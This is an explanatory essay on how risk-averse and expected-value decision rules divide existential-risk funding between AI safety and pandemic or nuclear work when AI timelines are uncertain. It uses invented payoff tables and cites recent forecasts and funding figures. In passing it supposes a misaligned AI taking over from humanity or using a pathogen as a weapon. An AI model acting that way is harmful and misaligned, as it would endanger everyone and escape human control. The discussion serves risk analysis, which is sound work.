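# Risk-averse decision rules for dividing existential-risk funding when AI timelines are uncertain

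## The funding choice, AI timelines and a worked example

An existential risk is a risk of something that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Philanthropists who try to reduce such risks mostly worry about advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and must divide limited money among them. The division depends a good deal on when transformative AI will arrive, which nobody knows. This is AI that changes civilisation drastically, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, or by being able to take over from humanity if it is misaligned (pursues goals its makers did not intend). A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over when it will arrive.

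The choice is between funding to reduce catastrophic risk from AI (AI-focused work) and funding to reduce the risk of pandemics, nuclear war and other non-AI catastrophes (other catastrophic-risk work). The usual advice to a funder is to maximise expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Some philosophers and economists think this makes funders too willing to stake everything on one guess. Some of the alternative rules they propose give extra weight to bad outcomes, others penalise options whose probabilities nobody knows precisely, and others ignore probabilities altogether. These rules can differ on how much to hedge and on whether a funder should move money every time the forecasts change.

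### How timelines change the value of the work

Much work against pandemics and nuclear war, such as negotiating treaties, building stockpiles and training specialists, takes years to have an effect, and transformative AI might arrive first. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the resulting loss of value for a book that would need about five years to have any real impact. Ord gives transformative AI roughly a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. In general, a project that has an effect only after T years, and is worthless if AI arrives sooner, keeps a fraction 1 − F(T) of its value, where F(T) is the probability that AI arrives within T years. If the five-year probability were 60%, the book would keep 40% of its value.

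The formula undervalues projects that provide benefits as they run. If AI makes a twenty-year pathogen surveillance programme obsolete in year five, the programme will still have provided five years of protection. Those years matter a lot because a catastrophe before AI arrives would destroy everything that would have come afterwards.

Short timelines also raise the worry that AI will make the work irrelevant even if the work succeeds. If AI is aligned, it may design far better vaccines and detection systems than today's grants can buy. If it is misaligned and takes over, the defences funded today will protect nobody. If the outcome is less clear-cut, institutions and technologies may change so much that plans from 2026 no longer fit.

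None of these possibilities removes all the value of other catastrophic-risk work. A vaccine design still needs trials, factories and people willing to take the vaccine, and the rivalry between nuclear powers isn't caused by a lack of intelligence. A possible takeover reduces value only in proportion to its probability, so a funder who thinks it 10% likely should discount the benefits that would come after it by about 10%. AI-focused work can also go out of date, and research on current systems could do so as badly as a pandemic plan. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models, and that by 2035 there may well be different leading companies and a very different politics of AI.

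AI can also make other catastrophic-risk work more valuable, most clearly work on pandemics. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs both knowledge and materials. If AI supplies the knowledge, control over the materials becomes the main remaining barrier, and a grant to tighten that control becomes more valuable. A misaligned AI might itself use a pathogen as a weapon, in which case biological defences would also help protect against AI. The argument for nuclear work is less direct and rests mostly on the hope that states at lower risk of war with each other would find it easier to agree on limits for AI.

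The value of AI-focused work also varies with timelines, and on the whole it is probably higher when they are short. Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable. If transformative AI comes late, more people and money will have entered the field by then. But slow AI projects can do very well if it comes late, because the growth of fields and organisations compounds. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would remain their best option about half the time after allowing for timelines. So a funder should treat "AI-focused work does better under short timelines" as a rough tendency of a whole portfolio, with many individual grants as exceptions.

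### How wide the credible timelines are

Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The argument in Forethought's essay for such a broad distribution has two parts. First, well-informed people disagree, and a narrow distribution would require near-certainty that one's own side has better foresight than the others. Second, many of the people on each side hold broad distributions.

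Ord's main example is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is well known for expecting short timelines. Ord reports that Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030 and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, so a funder who heard only the median would miss how uncertain the forecast was. By American presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later.

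Those figures are already out of date. In early November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to estimate that this doubling implies a tenfold speed-up in researchers' labour, with wide uncertainty. Better algorithms are only one input to progress, alongside computing power, so they must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, so it must have sped up even more. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

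Kokotajlo's group revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they infer from METR's estimate.

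Others have also shortened their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several revisions from that month, including those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, had already shortened his estimate to two to three years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full breadth of human cognitive abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

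The main reply to the November forecasts is that they treat two steps as one. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this shows much about what follows. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI research, which faster AI research does not by itself produce. Someone who in October expected progress to stall at that step has had little reason to change their mind since. This seems right about the evidence, but it gives no positive reason to expect a stall, and Tadepalli does not claim to have settled whether there will be one.

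Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much longer forecasts, from a panel surveyed in April and May, before METR's findings. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047. As a rough estimate, multiplying the experts' 80% by their conditional chances gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by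 2050.

There is some reason to move those dates earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it by less. Over a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasts of transformative AI concern its effects on the whole world, so the errors on mathematics and revenue suggest that the panel's dates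 are too late but don't show how far to move them.

A funder cannot just copy any of these numbers, because their milestones and conditions differ. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, explained in August 2026 that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. A funder needs a probability that includes the chance of a slowdown. If, hypothetically, an early arrival has a 60% chance without intervention, and there is a 25% chance of an intervention that rules it out, the probability to use is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%.

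### What a large funder is doing

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is expanding its funding for both AI safety and biosecurity. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

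The funder says it is expanding its AI work partly because timelines have shortened and partly because it expects a wave of new philanthropic money, which organisations can use well only if they have had time to hire and plan. It also thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if timelines turned out long. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams, organised by theme, hedge across different arrival dates. This hedging applies only within the AI budget. The split between AI-focused work and biosecurity is a separate decision, and the announcement gives no formula for it.

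### The worked example

We can use a small example to compare decision rules for that choice. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of what real grants achieve.

A funder has $100 million to divide, in ten units of $10 million, between AI-focused work and other catastrophic-risk work. Each possible division is an *option*. Timelines are either short or long. These are the two *states*, meaning ways the world might be that the funder's choice does not affect. An *outcome* is what a given option produces in a given state. Each unit produces the following points of value.

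| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of AI-focused work | 10 | 2 |
| One unit of other catastrophic-risk work | 1 | 6 |

Let a be the share of the money that goes to AI-focused work, so that 10a units go there and 10(1 − a) go to the other work. If timelines are short, the money achieves 10a × 10 + 10(1 − a) × 1 = 10(1 + 9a) points. If timelines are long, it achieves 10a × 2 + 10(1 − a) × 6 = 10(6 − 4a) points.

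| AI share, a | Points if short | Points if long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 32.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 77.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 |

In the algebra, a can take any value from 0 to 1, including shares such as 0.25 that mean splitting a unit in half. Moving one unit from other work to AI-focused work gains 9 points if timelines are short and loses 4 if they are long.

Let p be the *probability* that timelines are short, which leaves 1 − p for long. The *expected value* of an option is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

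10p(1 + 9a) + 10(1 − p)(6 − 4a)

With p at 0.3 and an even split, that is 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 40, or 44.5 points.

The value of p depends on the cutoff for "short". If "short" means transformative AI before 2031, Ord's distribution gives a p of about 0.2. The median Ord reported for Kokotajlo implies about 0.5, and the November forecasts from Kokotajlo's group already give 0.35 to 0.65 by the end of 2027, without allowing for a deliberate slowdown. The expert panel's answers imply a p well under 0.2. These conversions are rough because the milestones differ, but a funder who consulted all four sources could defend almost any p from 0.1 to 0.7.

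The example makes three deliberate simplifications. First, each unit of a given kind of work achieves as much as the one before it, so any split must come from the decision rule. Real funders run out of good grants, which gives them a reason to split money even if they are not cautious. Second, the example treats p as independent of a. This is a fair approximation for most grants but a poor one for a campaign to pause AI development, which aims to change p. Third, every grant does at least some good. Real grants can do harm, for instance if work meant to make AI safer also brings it sooner, and this possibility matters a great deal to some cautious donors.

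### The value of the world and the difference a donor makes

The points in the tables measure how much difference the money makes, not how good the world is. For example, a donor might pay for pandemic defences in a century that never has a serious pandemic, in which case the world does well but the donation makes no difference. Or a donor's AI grants might avert half the damage from a terrible transition, making a huge difference even though the world still goes badly.

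Suppose that without the donation the world would be worth S points if timelines are short and L if they are long. The donation raises these values to S + 10(1 + 9a) and L + 10(6 − 4a), respectively. Someone who maximises expected value can ignore S and L, because they add the same amount, pS + (1 − p)L, to the expected value of every option.

Because of this distinction, two risk-averse donors could agree on every number in the example and still want to move money in opposite directions. A donor who is cautious about the world gives extra weight to the state in which the world as a whole goes worse. If short timelines are more dangerous, so that S is far below L, that is the short-timelines state however the donor splits the money. A donor who is cautious about their own contribution gives extra weight to the state in which their money achieves less, which depends on the split. If everything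 goes to AI-focused work, the money achieves less under long timelines (20 points, against 100 under short timelines). If everything goes to other work, it achieves less under short timelines (10 points, against 60 under long timelines).

### Testing for a fixed share

Some funders would like to set aside a portion of the budget for each kind of work and keep it unchanged while forecasters disagree. We can check whether a decision rule supports this by holding the payoffs fixed, calculating the best a for every value of p from 0 to 1, and plotting a against p. The rule yields a *fixed share* (a bucket-like allocation) if the line has a flat stretch at a height strictly between 0 and 1.

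The word "strictly" excludes a rule that puts nothing into AI-focused work while p is below some threshold and everything into it above. The line for that rule is flat almost everywhere, but at heights 0 and 1, so only one kind of work receives money at any moment. A funder who sets a equal to p funds both kinds of work at every p except 0 and 1, but this split moves with p. Its line has no flat part, so each new forecast calls for a new budget. A funder who holds a at 0.4 for every p between 0.2 and 0.6 has a fixed share over that range, even if the line climbs steeply on either side.

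The wider the flat stretch, the more useful it is. Given how far forecasts moved between August and November 2026, a share that stays constant only while p is between 0.34 and 0.36 would give a funder almost no stability. A share that stays constant from 0.2 to 0.6 would let people with quite different timelines agree on a budget without first agreeing on a date.

A funder's spending record cannot replace the test, which varies p and holds the payoffs constant. AI received about 85% of the money Coefficient Giving reports for its AI and biosecurity programmes in 2024 and about 84% in 2025, which looks like a fixed share. But in those two years the total more than doubled and the stock of fundable projects also changed, so a budget that followed the forecasts closely could have produced the same percentages by coincidence.

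## Expected value: when it concentrates money and when it splits it

A funder who maximises expected value in the worked example puts the whole $100 million into one kind of work. A unit of AI-focused work achieves 10 points if timelines are short and 2 if they are long, so its expected value is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. A unit of other catastrophic-risk work has an expected value of p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 5p. The two are equal when 13p = 4, so the threshold is p = 4/13, or about 0.308.

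Above the threshold, moving a unit into AI-focused work always raises the expected value. The tenth unit achieves as much there as the first, so the funder has no reason to stop until all the money has moved. Below the threshold, expected value is highest when everything goes to other work, for the same reason. At p = 0.5, putting everything into AI-focused work scores 60 points, putting everything into other work scores 35, and an even split scores 47.5, halfway between.

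Near the threshold, a small change in p moves the whole budget but barely changes the expected value. At p = 0.30, other work leads by 45 points to 44. At p = 0.31, AI-focused work leads by 44.8 to 44.5. A revision of one percentage point moves $100 million for a gain of 0.3 points, so a funder this close to the threshold could split the money to avoid closing a programme and lose almost no expected value. The choice matters more further from the threshold. At p = 0.2, roughly what Ord's forecast implies, other work leads by 50 points to 36. At p = 0.5, roughly what Kokotajlo's earlier forecast implies, AI-focused work leads by 25 points. On these invented payoffs, two people with those forecasts would give their whole budgets to different causes, even though both expect AI to change the world.

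### Diminishing returns

In practice good grants run out, so later ones usually achieve less per dollar. One common way to model this is to assume that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value, which makes value proportional to the logarithm of spending. If we keep the expected values above as scale factors, the funder now chooses the AI share a to maximise

(2 + 8p) ln a + (6 − 5p) ln(1 − a)

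The next dollar is worth an amount proportional to (2 + 8p)/a in AI-focused work and (6 − 5p)/(1 − a) in other work. If one of these were larger, moving a dollar towards it would help, so at the best split they are equal. Solving for a gives

a = (2 + 8p) / (8 + 3p)

This puts 49% of the money into AI-focused work at p = 0.3, 63% at 0.5 and 75% at 0.7. The funder still cares only about the average result. They fund both kinds of work because the best pandemic grants beat the fiftieth-best AI grant, not out of caution.

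How much they split depends on how quickly returns fall. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites two assumptions that Coefficient Giving has used. By default it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic. For GiveWell, which recommends mainly global health charities, it used a gentler curve in 2021, on which 1% more spending lowers the value of the next dollar by about 0.375%, compared with 1% on the logarithmic curve. The post suggests that mathematical convenience may be part of the appeal of such curves. Applying both to the worked example gives these AI shares:

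| p | Constant returns | Gentler curve | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 81% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 95% | 75% |

Nobody has measured either curve for existential-risk grants, so the percentages are only illustrations. Under the logarithmic curve, the first dollar in an empty field is infinitely valuable. This artificial feature is why AI-focused work gets 25% of the money even when short timelines are impossible.

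These shares all change with p. With logarithmic returns, each ten-percentage-point rise in p adds between five and nine points to the AI share. The budget changes more gradually than it does with constant returns, but two funders with different forecasts will always want different budgets.

### Large funders and small donors

Returns diminish as total spending by all donors grows, and a small donor hardly changes that total. Suppose p is 0.5, returns are logarithmic, and other people already spend $60 million on AI-focused work and $40 million on other work. The next million is worth 6/60, or 0.100, in AI-focused work and 3.5/40, or 0.088, in other work. Someone with $1,000 maximizes expected value by giving all of it to AI-focused work, because the first $500 barely changes the comparison. If other people already spent $70 million on AI-focused work and $30 million on other work, the same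 donor would maximize expected value by giving everything to other work.

A large donation changes the marginal value of the work it funds. If current spending is $60 million on AI-focused work and $40 million on the rest, the two become equally valuable at the margin once AI-focused work receives another $8.6 million. A donor with less than that should give only to AI-focused work. A funder with $100 million should give about $66 million to AI-focused work and $34 million to the rest, which brings combined spending to the best split.

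Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argues that small donors should give to only one charity. His example is a donor who plans to give to both CARE, an aid charity, and the American Cancer Society. If they think CARE deserves their first donation, hearing that a stranger has just given to CARE shouldn't change their mind. Their own first donation reduces the need no more than the stranger's did, so it is no reason to send the second one elsewhere. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, reaches a similar view about typical individuals. He finds good reasons to split donations that are consistent with maximising expected utility, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions.

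Large funders can still get the split wrong if they base it on each field's average results. A field with excellent past results may have no good grants left, and there may be an outstanding project in a field with a poor average. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, argued in 2026 that budgets for whole cause areas become outdated as the value of further funding shifts, and that funders should compare specific projects across areas. In the worked example, this would mean comparing the next AI grant with the next pandemic grant and dividing the money through many such comparisons.

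### Why one risk affects the value of reducing another

The worked example adds up the good done by each kind of work. For extinction risks this is only an approximation, because humanity has to survive all of them. If the chance of surviving AI is s₁ and the independent chance of surviving everything else is s₂, the chance of surviving both is s₁ × s₂. Raising s₁ by x raises the overall chance by x × s₂. Work on AI risk is therefore worth more when the other risks are low, and vice versa.

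For someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% and the other risks at 5%, cutting AI risk by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to overall survival. Cutting the other risks by one point adds only 0.5, because half the time humanity would not have lived to benefit. So a high estimate of AI risk favours AI-focused work even when a dollar buys the same reduction in either risk.

The effect is weaker when the risks are smaller. A critic argued to Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, that funders can simply add up the reductions if every risk is below about 10%, and Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. If the first chance is 80%, the advantage rises to about 24%. Uncertainty about what a grant achieves is usually much larger than these differences.

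The interaction can also justify splitting the money even when neither field has diminishing returns. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) derives the best allocation when each dollar spent on a risk adds a constant amount to the chance of surviving it. The money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of current survival chance to improvement per dollar. Spending on that risk raises its ratio. If that ratio reaches the next-lowest one, the funder should start funding both risks.

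For example, suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 40% and 60%, and that $100 million spent on either would add 30 percentage points. Spending everything on the worse risk gives an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The best allocation is about $83 million for the worse risk and $17 million for the other, which raises the chance of surviving each to 65% and the overall chance to 42.25%. An even split gives 41.25%.

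With more realistic numbers, this reason for splitting nearly disappears. If the chances of surviving the two risks are 90% and 97%, and $100 million adds one percentage point to either, the funder would have to spend $700 million on the worse risk before it was worth spending anything on the other. So for most budgets, the interaction changes which risk to fund first, and diminishing returns are a much stronger reason to fund both.

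### How people divide money between risks

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people allocate money this way. They asked participants to imagine directing an organisation that reduces existential risk and to divide $100 million among three independent risks, minimising the probability that any disaster happened. For each risk, participants saw the probability of disaster and how far the full budget would reduce it. The researchers built 120 problems and gave each person six. Their results cover 2,072 Americans who passed an attention check, 783 of them in the first experiment.

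Participants in that experiment spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured the spread by entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get equal amounts. The average was 1.03 for the participants and 0.83 for the best allocations. People rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, but they didn't give enough extra to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model of the allocations, the weight on survival chances was 0.97 for the participants and 3.63 for the best allocations. The weights on how far money could reduce a risk were much closer, at 2.39 and 2.98.

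A second experiment presented the problem in two ways meant to make it easier. One group of 797 people saw chances of survival instead of chances of disaster. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance, which contains the ratio needed to find the best allocation. Neither change improved the allocations. In the second group, 59% of the people recruited failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the first. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk, so they don't have to compare separate projects in their heads.

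Risk aversion is a poor explanation for the even spreading. Only two outcomes mattered in the task, at least one disaster or none, so people should choose the budget most likely to prevent every disaster, however risk-averse they are. A more likely explanation is a habit of dividing things evenly, which other researchers have found in people choosing pension investments. It is unclear how much professional grantmakers share this habit, because the participants were members of the public facing unfamiliar problems, with much larger risks and much more powerful grants than any real funder sees.

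### Leverage in short and long timelines

To decide where money should go, a funder needs to know both the probability of short timelines and how much a dollar would change the outcome under short and long timelines, which people in the field call leverage. In the worked example, AI-focused work has a leverage of 10 points per unit under short timelines and 2 under long ones.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether the advantage is that large. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The usual argument for prioritizing the earliest date is that fewer people are working on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is higher, so each contribution matters more. But later dates leave time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better.

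The value of reducing takeover risk is the reduction in probability multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The note adds that the value of that future may depend on when AI arrives, which the usual argument leaves out. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because the sudden transition in the 2027 scenario makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that such a future is worth 55–90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence by 2045. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

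Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear that bar, but that funders probably don't. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, because new organisations take time to build and there are few people to hire. In a slower transition, funders might also be able to buy large amounts of research from AI systems at about human level. Forethought therefore places the best opportunities for funding work against takeover towards the later end of a 2-to-10-year range. It describes all this as rough work. The estimates of the future's value are especially speculative, since they depend on guesses about which country will lead in AI and how it will use that lead.

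If "short" means before 2031, Forethought's 2035 scenario counts as a long timeline in the worked example, so their argument is a reason to raise the 2 in the table. Changing it to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.31 to 0.18. A funder with a p of 0.2 would then move all their money from other work to AI-focused work, even though their forecast hadn't changed. But some of the same reasoning supports other catastrophic-risk work. Forethought thinks the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high annual risk of engineered pandemics and great-power war, and the longer that period lasts, the more there is for such work to prevent.

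### Hedging towards short timelines

In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Ord recommends hedging against transformative AI coming soon, when the world will be least prepared. He means giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. Doing so can be consistent with maximizing expected value.

At p = 0.3 in the worked example, short timelines contribute 10 × 0.3, or 3 points, to the expected value of a unit of AI-focused work. Long timelines contribute 2 × 0.7, or 1.4. So 68% of the value comes from a case that is only 30% likely, and someone planning AI grants should give that case the most attention even if they are not risk-averse.

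Trevor Levin does a similar calculation in *Timelines to what?* (2026), based on when people will make the most important decisions about AI. He uses rough figures from the AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. To allow for leverage, Levin multiplies the first period by three and the last by one third. After rescaling to 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The result depends mostly on the multipliers, which Levin adapted from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. He says they may be totally wrong. Someone persuaded by Forethought's argument about funders would choose more even multipliers and get a much smaller tilt toward the early years.

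Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge more, but is less sure about people who already work on AI risk. He suspects that they already hedge strongly and may even be betting on an early arrival. One sign is that he sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He admits that it is hard to know what the field's whole portfolio looks like.

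Two readers of Forethought's essay disagreed with him for different reasons. One argued in a comment that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. The other said the field doesn't hedge well, because it spends too much on trying to solve alignment and too little on trying to delay AI. Both objections are compatible with maximising expected value. The first is about how useful work remains if timelines differ from those it was aimed at, and the second is about which projects would help most if time is short.

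For the same reason, nobody can infer risk aversion just from seeing a funder split its money. Suppose a funder with a p of 0.5 gives 63% to AI-focused work. If returns are logarithmic, this split maximises expected value. If returns are constant, it scores about 51 points out of a possible 60, so the funder must have had some reason other than maximising expected value. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need the funder's estimate of what the next million dollars would achieve in each area. If the two estimates are equal, expected value explains the split. If the funder thinks the next million would do more good in AI-focused work but still gives it to pandemic preparedness, possible explanations include risk aversion and a habit of sharing money out.

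## Risk aversion about how the world turns out

If a funder believes AI grants would do more good, whether caution justifies giving part of the budget to pandemic preparedness depends on what the funder wants to avoid. A funder with world-level risk aversion, meaning caution about how the world as a whole turns out, will usually still put the whole budget into one kind of work, though perhaps not the kind that maximises expected value.

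Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* calls this attitude "avoiding the worst" and distinguishes it from the fear that one's own money will achieve nothing and from a dislike of unknown probabilities. Its model uses risk-weighted expected utility, a rule the philosopher Lara Buchak developed.

### Buchak's rule

Buchak illustrates the rule with a trip to the beach. The day has a 20% chance of being cold, a 40% chance of being warm and a 40% chance of being hot. The trip's utility, a number for how good the outcome is, would be 2 on a cold day, 3 on a warm day and 6 on a hot day. The expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

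We can reach the same total by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. The trip is certain to give at least 2. It has an 80% chance of giving at least 1 more, and a 40% chance of giving 3 on top of that. So the expected utility is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3, which is 4.

Under Buchak's rule, each improvement counts by a function r of its probability, called the risk function, instead of by the probability itself. If r(p) = p², the 80% chance counts as 0.64 and the 40% chance as 0.16. The trip is then worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3, or 3.12. For outcomes ordered from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, the formula is

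REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The function r must equal 0 at probability 0 and 1 at probability 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, like p², small chances of improvement shrink proportionally more than large ones, and the person is risk-avoidant.

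A risk-avoidant person can turn down a bet that is good on average. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 200. The expected value is 50, but with r(p) = p² the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −25.

The formula also gives each outcome a weight. In the beach example, the cold day gets 0.36, the warm day 0.48 and the hot day 0.16, compared with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. These weights depend on how the outcomes are ranked from worst to best. If the heat were unbearable and the hot day were the worst of the three, its weight would be 0.64, with the same probability of 0.4.

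### The difference from a concave utility function

Economists usually explain caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of something adds less utility than the one before. Someone who prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100 may have less use for the second $50 than for the first. Or they may value each $50 equally but give a 50% chance of the second less than half the weight they would give a certainty. Buchak's rule allows either explanation, or both together. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) notes that, on this view, two people with the same probabilities and utilities can still disagree about what a gamble is worth.

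Diminishing value is a less natural reason for caution when the good is other people's lives, since the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. But the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that the standard axioms of expected utility do not require anyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved. A person can satisfy the axioms and accept that the value of saving lives rises in proportion to their number, yet still be as cautious about that value as they like.

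With a concave function, the extra weight on a bad world depends on how bad it is, whereas with Buchak's rule it depends only on the world's place in the ranking and on the probabilities. The economist Charles Jones's 2024 model of AI illustrates how much curvature can matter. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that, in this model, explosive growth from AI outweighs the accompanying existential risk only if people have close to logarithmic utility or expect to live much longer. If utility flattens faster, a much richer world isn't enough better than the present one to justify the risk.

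### Insurance, steady gains and lottery tickets

Buchak compares three kinds of programme that raise expected utility by the same amount. *Existential insurance* lowers the probability of a massively bad event, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. A *steady increase* programme makes things slightly better in ordinary circumstances, for example by handing out mosquito nets. An *existential lottery* ticket raises the probability of a massively good event, such as settling other planets.

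In her example, the bad event has a utility of −100, the ordinary outcome 0 and the good event 100. If we set their probabilities at 10%, 80% and 10% and use r(p) = p², the programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | What it changes | Gain in expected utility | Gain in risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Bad event falls from 10% to 9% | 1 | 1.81 |
| Steady increase | Ordinary outcome rises from 0 to 1.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
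| Existential lottery | Good event rises from 10% to 11% | 1 | 0.21 |

Every strictly risk-avoidant person ranks the three in this order, whatever the exact shape of r, and every strictly risk-seeking person ranks them in the reverse order. A person who is cautious about how the world turns out wants help to arrive where things are going worst, even if it probably won't be needed, and so doesn't put the steady programme first, although it is the most likely to do some good. The ranking assumes equal expected gains. If the steady programme had twice the expected gain of the insurance, it would come out ahead here, by 2.00 to 1.81.

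### Is work on AI insurance or a lottery ticket?

Research that prevents an AI takeover resembles insurance, but people often fund it because of how good the future could be with aligned AI. Suppose a grant moves half a percentage point of probability directly from the bad event to the good one. Its expected gain is 1, the same as the other programmes, and its risk-weighted gain is about 1.005. The grant is therefore equal parts insurance and lottery ticket, and the risk-avoidant donor ranks it with the steady programme, well below pure insurance.

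Other AI-focused work mainly offers a chance of a much better future, rather than protection against a bad one. An example is helping institutions use aligned AI well, if the future would otherwise be decent but unremarkable. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many interventions can substantially change the long-term future without reducing existential risk, which is a reason not to make that risk the only priority. A donor who agrees may assign such projects a high expected value, but risk aversion about how the world turns out lowers their rank.

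Forethought also shows that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures had one of only two values. Buchak's rule would not change the choice in that case either. The risk-weighted value of an option would be the value of the bad outcome plus r(P) times the difference in value between the two outcomes, where P is the probability of the good one. As long as r rises with P, the best option is the one with the highest P, which also has the highest expected value. Lowering the chance of the bad outcome is the same as raising the chance of the good one, so insuring against the first is no different from betting on the second. Risk aversion about how the world turns out can therefore change a funder's choice only if the possible outcomes have at least three different values.

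Biosecurity is mostly insurance when it aims at pandemics that could end civilisation. Some of it would also help in years without a catastrophe, because better ventilation and faster vaccines would reduce ordinary disease. Nuclear work has less of this everyday benefit, so it is closer to pure insurance.

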